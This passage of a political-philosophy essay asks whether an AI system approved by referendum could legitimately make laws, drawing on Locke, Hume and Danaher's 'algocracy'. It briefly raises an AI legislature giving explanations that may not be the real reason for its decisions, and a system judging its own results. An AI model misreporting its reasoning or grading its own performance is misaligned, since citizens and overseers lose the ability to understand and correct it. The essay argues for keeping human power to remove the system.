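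Yet the people may not need a trustee with a conscience. Locke's trust mainly lets them take power back when its holder misuses it, and they can take power from a machine without punishing or shaming it. The argument from sections 94 and 138 therefore gives them a good reason to insist that the humans who build and run the system be subject to its laws and answer for it in court, but it doesn't show that a free vote for a system they can remove would have no authority.

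### Other hands or an instrument?

That raises the question of who has received the power. Section 141 forbids lawmakers to place it in "other hands", and Locke assumed these would be people's hands. If an AI system is only an instrument, like a pen or a calculator, nobody can transfer power to it, and whoever directs it is the real lawmaker. If it forms judgements that no one else controls, it looks much more like a separate holder of the power.

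Governments have an incentive to choose the description that suits them. Rama could give Diella the rank of a minister at home and call it an instrument abroad. The Emirati decree-law says that AI only assists officials, which leaves their legal powers unchanged. As with the emissions statute, these labels matter less than who can predict the system's next rule and who can change it beforehand. If a company's engineers can do both, the 70 per cent have put the company in charge. A ballot paper that named only the system then misled them, so their consent is doubtful even on the view that only consent matters.

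If the engineers can do neither, the system has become the lawmaker, and the doubts about whether it can be a trustee apply in full. Supporters of the amendment cannot easily call the system a mere tool when asked whether it can owe duties, and an impartial legislator when asked who controls it. Who makes the law may also change over time. A public agency might direct the system closely in the first year and depend on it completely by the tenth, with no obvious moment for voters to object.

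An amendment could deal with part of this by giving lawmaking power to a small elected board that must use the system but may overrule it. That would suit Locke better, because voters would know who held the power and could remove them. But if the board never overruled the system, in practice this would be no different from an AI legislature.

### What if it governs better?

The arguments so far assume that consent matters a great deal. Someone who rejects consent as the test would start with the people whom bad laws hurt. Suppose a human parliament takes six years to ban a poisonous lining in water pipes because the manufacturers lobby against it, and an AI legislature would have banned it in a week. The children who drank the water had not consented to the parliament in any serious sense, and its election would be little comfort to them. If Hume was right that people must obey because society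 needs government, a government that meets that need much better seems to have a better claim to obedience. Locke gives this argument some support, since he said laws should have no purpose but the good of the people.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher used "algocracy" for systems of government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He accepted that such systems might produce better decisions, but argued that public decisions also need a procedure that people can take part in and understand, and that relying on algorithms they cannot follow threatens this. He built on the philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by experts, that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to command them. Danaher considered both resisting algocracy and finding ways to live with it, and was not optimistic about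 either.

A referendum doesn't meet Danaher's objection, because it lets people take part once, in choosing the system, and excludes them from every later decision. On this point his standard is stricter than Locke's, since Locke would have accepted a hereditary senate that never consulted the public. Part of Danaher's worry is out of date, because a current language model could explain each new law to every citizen in plain words and read all their replies. But a clear explanation may not give the real reason for a decision, and citizens would still not be making the decisions themselves.

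One problem with the argument from results is that somebody has to judge them. The ban on the pipe lining was easy to judge because nobody wants children to be poisoned. But most laws trade one good thing for another, such as cheaper housing for open countryside, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether the trade is worthwhile. If the system decides how much each is worth and then judges its own results, a favorable judgment is weak evidence that it governs well. If the public judges, it needs reliable information and a way to act when it finds the results bad. So even someone who cares only about results has a strong reason to keep the power to remove the system, unless they are sure it will never get worse.
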